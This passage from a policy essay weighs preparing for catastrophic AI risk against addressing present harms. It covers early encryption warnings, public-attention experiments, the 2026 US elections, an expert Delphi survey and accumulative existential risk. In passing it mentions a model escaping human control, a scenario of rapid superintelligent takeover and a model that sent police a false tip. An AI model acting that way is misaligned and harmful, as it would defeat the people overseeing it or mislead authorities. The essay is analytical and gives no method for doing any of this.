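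The argument's most serious weakness is the record of the governments that would have to carry out the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that American efforts to build resilience have been "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can pressure a few companies. A government that takes their advice to wait but doesn't build resilience has no plan, and they warn that it may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

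### The encryption warnings of December 2026

People recently prepared for a threat to encryption long before it was certain. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break widely used kinds of encryption. Nobody had such a machine or knew when one would exist, but the US standards agency NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and issued the first "post-quantum" standards in 2024.

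On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. The threat came from AI rather than a quantum computer, but the new standards do not share these weaknesses because they rely on different mathematics. Both companies moved their own switch to the standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. If NIST had started looking for new standards only after this discovery and had again taken eight years, they would not have been ready until about 2034.

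Even with the standards ready, the switch takes time. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The National Security Agency (NSA) also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, presumably to read them later. If a message has to stay secret for ten years, a warning that comes a year after it was intercepted is too late to protect it.

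The companies are temporarily withholding their methods, which is the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. In this case, withholding works together with resilience, because the delay is useful only if people have something safer to switch to.

This is a good argument for preparing early, but it does not prove that planning for a loss of control would work as well. Shor had shown exactly how the old encryption could fail, and cryptographers could test the replacements by trying to break them. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system would escape human control, or an agreed way to test whether a safeguard would stop it. Better encryption is also the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor support. It takes no power away from AI companies, so its success is not evidence for licensing models or blocking training runs.

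Nor has anyone shown that the preparations prevented a disaster. The American agencies said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still switch quickly. The companies described their findings two days later. In their statement, they did not name the affected algorithms or say exactly when they found the weaknesses, so outsiders can't calculate how much warning the discoveries gave.

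The replacements may also need replacing. In a separate set of papers, Anthropic described a quantum method of attacking the mathematics behind two of the new standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers found that the method needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The long-term concern is that if users scaled up the standards for extra protection, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

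CIRG expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the switch, because a quantum computer would break the old systems far more easily. It also recommends systems that let users replace algorithms quickly, and more standards based on different mathematics. Preparing only one replacement would repeat Britain's mistake of preparing for only one kind of pandemic.

### What both sides accept

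The joint essay of November 2025 shows that people who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on a lot of planning. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with people who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

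Even so, the two sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres and nuclear weapons. They supported independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. However, *AI 2027* expects other controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so it treats solving alignment as essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those controls.

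They also agreed that the development and deployment of strong AGI within the next decade would show that the normal-technology view had failed. This is a clear test, but governments can't wait for it as their warning, because by then they would have no time left to prepare. Automated AI research would be an earlier sign. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively, with each generation helping to build a better one.

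The evidence on that sign is mixed. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, *At a glance*, summarised early evidence from two case studies under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Both claims could be true. Anthropic's threshold can depend on the overall pace of progress, and AI may speed up research a great deal while people still choose the direction.

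Both sides wanted the public to learn about rapid progress quickly, because they thought a secret acceleration could be catastrophic. But Anthropic kept most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment from the public. Governments can't rely on early warnings if the companies that see them first can keep the details private.

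## The argument that present harms should come first

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have time to prepare for AI's worst dangers. Other critics say that AI is already doing serious harm, by misjudging job applicants or producing fake sexual images, and that talk of catastrophe makes it harder to help the victims.

This objection combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that warnings of catastrophe make the public worry less about present harms. The second is that planning for catastrophe takes money, staff and lawmakers' time away from work on those harms. The third is a moral claim that present harms matter more because they are certain and fall on identifiable people. No survey could settle the moral claim, and someone could accept it while rejecting the other two.

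### From the pause letter to the "visibility gap"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Four researchers known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, published the reply.

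Gebru and her co-authors wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with an imagined AI utopia or apocalypse. They said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers and workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs.

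Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* similarly argued that focusing on imagined risks does a disservice to people AI affects today.

Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made two further objections. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also said that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can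 safely ignore it.

Nature's worry about a race has proved better founded than its worry about regulation. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But concern about catastrophe has also led to laws in California, New York and the European Union that bind the largest developers.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds several of them weak. For example, the argument requires that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that the hype then draws effort away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which led more people to worry about extinction. The paper takes the complaint about executives more seriously, because those who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well divert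 attention from current harms.

More recent versions of the argument are about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Critics have also asked whose harms get overlooked. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that existential risk is mainly a concern of wealthy countries, while poorer ones already suffer from problems such as misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

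### Three experiments on public attention

The best test of the claim about attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

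Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
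| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Figures in bold are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.*

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

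The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the second study, where people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. After correction, the difference narrowly misses significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of alarming coverage, because participants read the headlines once and answered in the same session.

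The experiments also can't show what happens to budgets or legislation. A participant can rate both kinds of harm 8 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide them between the two. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far when it cites the experiments as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

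### Money, staff and lawmakers' time

Very little direct evidence shows whether planning for catastrophe takes resources from work on present harms. A good study would track grants, enforcement staff and legislative hearings for both kinds of harm over several years, and estimate what would have happened without the concern about catastrophe. The 2026 review lists questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention among those that Hoes and Gilardi leave open.

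In *The AI factions*, a guide to American AI politics, Gage (2026) counted $44.4 million in spending on the 2026 elections by groups that favour AI safety or tougher treatment of the industry, and found none by the "AI ethics" camp, which focuses on present harms. This imbalance does not prove that one cause took money from the other. Anthropic gave $40 million to a safety group called Public First Action, and it seems unlikely that the company would otherwise have given the money to artists who accuse AI companies of stealing their work. The imbalance does support Nature's complaint about who dominates the debate, because a developer's money helps determine which dangers Congress hears about.

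Britain made a clearer institutional choice in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias, a present harm, lost its place on the agenda of a well-funded public body. But fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms too, so the government was choosing security over social questions more than future harms over present ones. The announcement came three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and politics may explain it better than a shortage of staff.

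Chinese officials did the opposite when they included discrimination in the final standard for testing public AI services but dropped an earlier draft's concern with biological and chemical weapons. Officials can therefore neglect either kind of harm, depending on what their government already cares about.

### Whether present victims have a stronger claim

The moral claim assumes that present harms are certain and their victims identifiable, but both assumptions are less clear than they seem. Applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool rarely learn why, so many present victims are as anonymous as the future victims of a pandemic. If a catastrophe happened within ten years, most of the people it killed would be people who are already alive today.

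Certainty about the remedy matters more than certainty about the harm. An auditor can test a hiring tool before and after a repair and measure the difference, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a plan prevented. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government has $5 million. An audit programme would give 5,000 people a year a fair hearing for a job. Spending the same money on testing frontier models might cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans by 1 in 100 million, which would save 3.4 lives in expectation. At the usual $10 million per life, the testing is worth $34 million, so the audits are better value only if each fair hearing is worth more than $6,800. If the testing cuts the chance by only 1 in a billion, it is worth $3.4 million, less than it costs. A real official would also have to compare a measurable benefit with a guess.

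The argument for putting present victims first seems stronger when it rests on justice. A company that profits from a discriminatory product is wronging someone, and courts don't ask whether enforcing that person's rights is the best use of public money. This is a good reason to enforce the law against present harms even if preventing catastrophe would save more lives per dollar. It doesn't justify failing to plan for catastrophe, because the government also owes its citizens protection from disasters.

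### Jobs, electricity bills and the 2026 elections

People who worry most about catastrophe fear the reverse, that voters' everyday complaints will crowd out preparation for rare disasters, and they have some reason to. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose more after messages about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health than after messages about extinction. They recommend that campaigners talk about the nearer harms. This may win more supporters, but those supporters may be satisfied once Congress has dealt with chatbots and electricity prices.

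The American elections of November 2026 were a large but messy test. *The AI Election* (2026), a report by the campaign group Tech Oversight, found Democratic advertising about AI or technology companies in 136 races. Most of it linked the industry to the cost of living, data centres or corruption, while some concerned children or AI's dangers. According to Gage, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres helped shape key races for Congress.

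Groups that support AI safety still did well. Many worked through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but are not allowed to coordinate with candidates. The main industry network, Leading the Future, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Public First, a network which Anthropic helped fund, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

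That verdict is too favourable to Public First. The Democrats it backed won and most of its Republicans lost, as one would expect in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, whatever anyone spent on AI. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But more gave that answer about corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*. The results don't show that the public voted for planning for AI catastrophes.

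Anger about present harms may help laws on catastrophic risk pass Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes but expects a federal law early in 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. If Hashim is right, legislators who won their seats by campaigning on the cost of electricity will pass one of the world's strictest laws on catastrophic risk.

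The fear could still come true. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, point out that Democrats need policies that voters feel in their daily lives before the 2028 election. Voters would feel a lower electricity bill, but they would not notice a rehearsed plan for an escaped model unless it was needed.

### How 272 experts rank the risks

Experts don't divide neatly into those who prioritize present harms and those who prioritize future ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries assessed 24 risks in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their answers over several rounds.

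Each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as usual, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

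| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

False information is a familiar present harm, and in 2023 Gebru and colleagues had complained about concentrated power. The estimates for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% even with precautions. The panel evidently thought several present harms could become catastrophes.

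Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked twentieth out of 24 risks for severity, but eighth when each expert chose the three risks that worried them most. Some experts may have been giving weight to harms that already affect many people but are unlikely to kill a million.

The percentages should be read with caution. The financial threshold is low for a catastrophe, since AI would reach it without causing any deaths if it accounted for about a fifth of the estimated cost of one year's cybercrime. The experts also rated severity only in areas they knew, and people who study a danger may overestimate it. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm. The top five risks are within 0.05 points of each other, which is too close for a firm ranking.

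More importantly, Saeri and colleagues asked how bad each risk was, not what it would take to reduce it. Soares said of the Asilomar principles that risks should get attention according to how much good that attention can do. The experts thought practical precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by almost 10 percentage points, which might make competition a better target than some risks that would remain more likely even with precautions. But the experts may have understood "practical precautions" differently, so this comparison is rough.

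### Catastrophe by accumulation

One AI expert surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the top misconception about catastrophe was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops this idea into a theory in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one.

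In the accumulative version, civilisation ends through many smaller harms rather than a single event. AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, fraud and job losses each do limited damage, but they interact and weaken the systems a society needs to recover, such as markets, democratic institutions and public trust. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to another, and the collapse becomes irreversible.

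The danger could grow unnoticed. A country might at first be able to recover from any shock except the kind that comes once in 1,000 years. If decades of smaller harms left it unable to survive even the kind that comes once in 50 years, its yearly risk of collapse would have risen from 0.1% to 2%, although none of those harms had come close to destroying it.

Most current plans would miss this. California's law counts harm from a single incident, and companies base their thresholds on what one model can do. Britain's category of chronic risks fits better, but officials don't score those risks or plan for them as emergencies.

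*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that present harms can magnify other existential dangers. For example, a public that no longer trusts official information would be harder to protect in an engineered pandemic.

The theory gives people on both sides a reason to work together, but it has gaps. Societies have recovered from world wars and plagues, so its supporters need to explain why the collapse it describes would be permanent. Kasirzadeh also leaves identifying the critical thresholds to later work. Without them, officials can't tell which harms weaken society dangerously, and people could argue that almost any problem deserves a share of the budget for existential risk.

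The theory that present harms could accumulate into a catastrophe also cannot replace the moral claim that those harms matter in themselves. A hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants wrongs them even if it brings civilisation no closer to collapse. An official who funded work only on harms that might accumulate into a catastrophe would have no reason to help those applicants.

### Shared measures and real conflicts

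*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 Time article by Brauner and Chan, argued that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Incident reporting is a good example. The chatbot that produced thousands of sexualised images an hour and the model that sent police a false tip caused very different harms, but in both cases outsiders needed to know quickly what a company's system was doing. A reporting law that covered smaller harms would help current victims and give investigators practice before a disaster. Whistleblower protection, independent audits, technical staff in government and limits on the power of a few companies would also serve both aims.

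Other measures conflict. Gebru and colleagues want companies to publish their training data and model designs so outsiders can find bias and stolen work. Security specialists want companies to keep much of the same information secret, because a rival state could use it to build its own models. Giving regulators and vetted researchers confidential access would reduce the conflict, but an artist who wants to know whether a company used her paintings would still depend on them to check.

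Monitoring raises a similar problem. A company that scans every conversation for signs of a biological attack also reads what people tell a chatbot about their health or their marriage. It can limit who sees the results and how long it keeps them, but it can't catch a careful attacker without examining many innocent people's conversations.

Competition over testing is easier to resolve. If one small team has only the European code's 20 working days to check a new model for both biased medical advice and help with pathogens, every day spent on one leaves a day less for the other. A second team would remove most of that conflict, and its salaries would be tiny compared with what the developer spent on the model.
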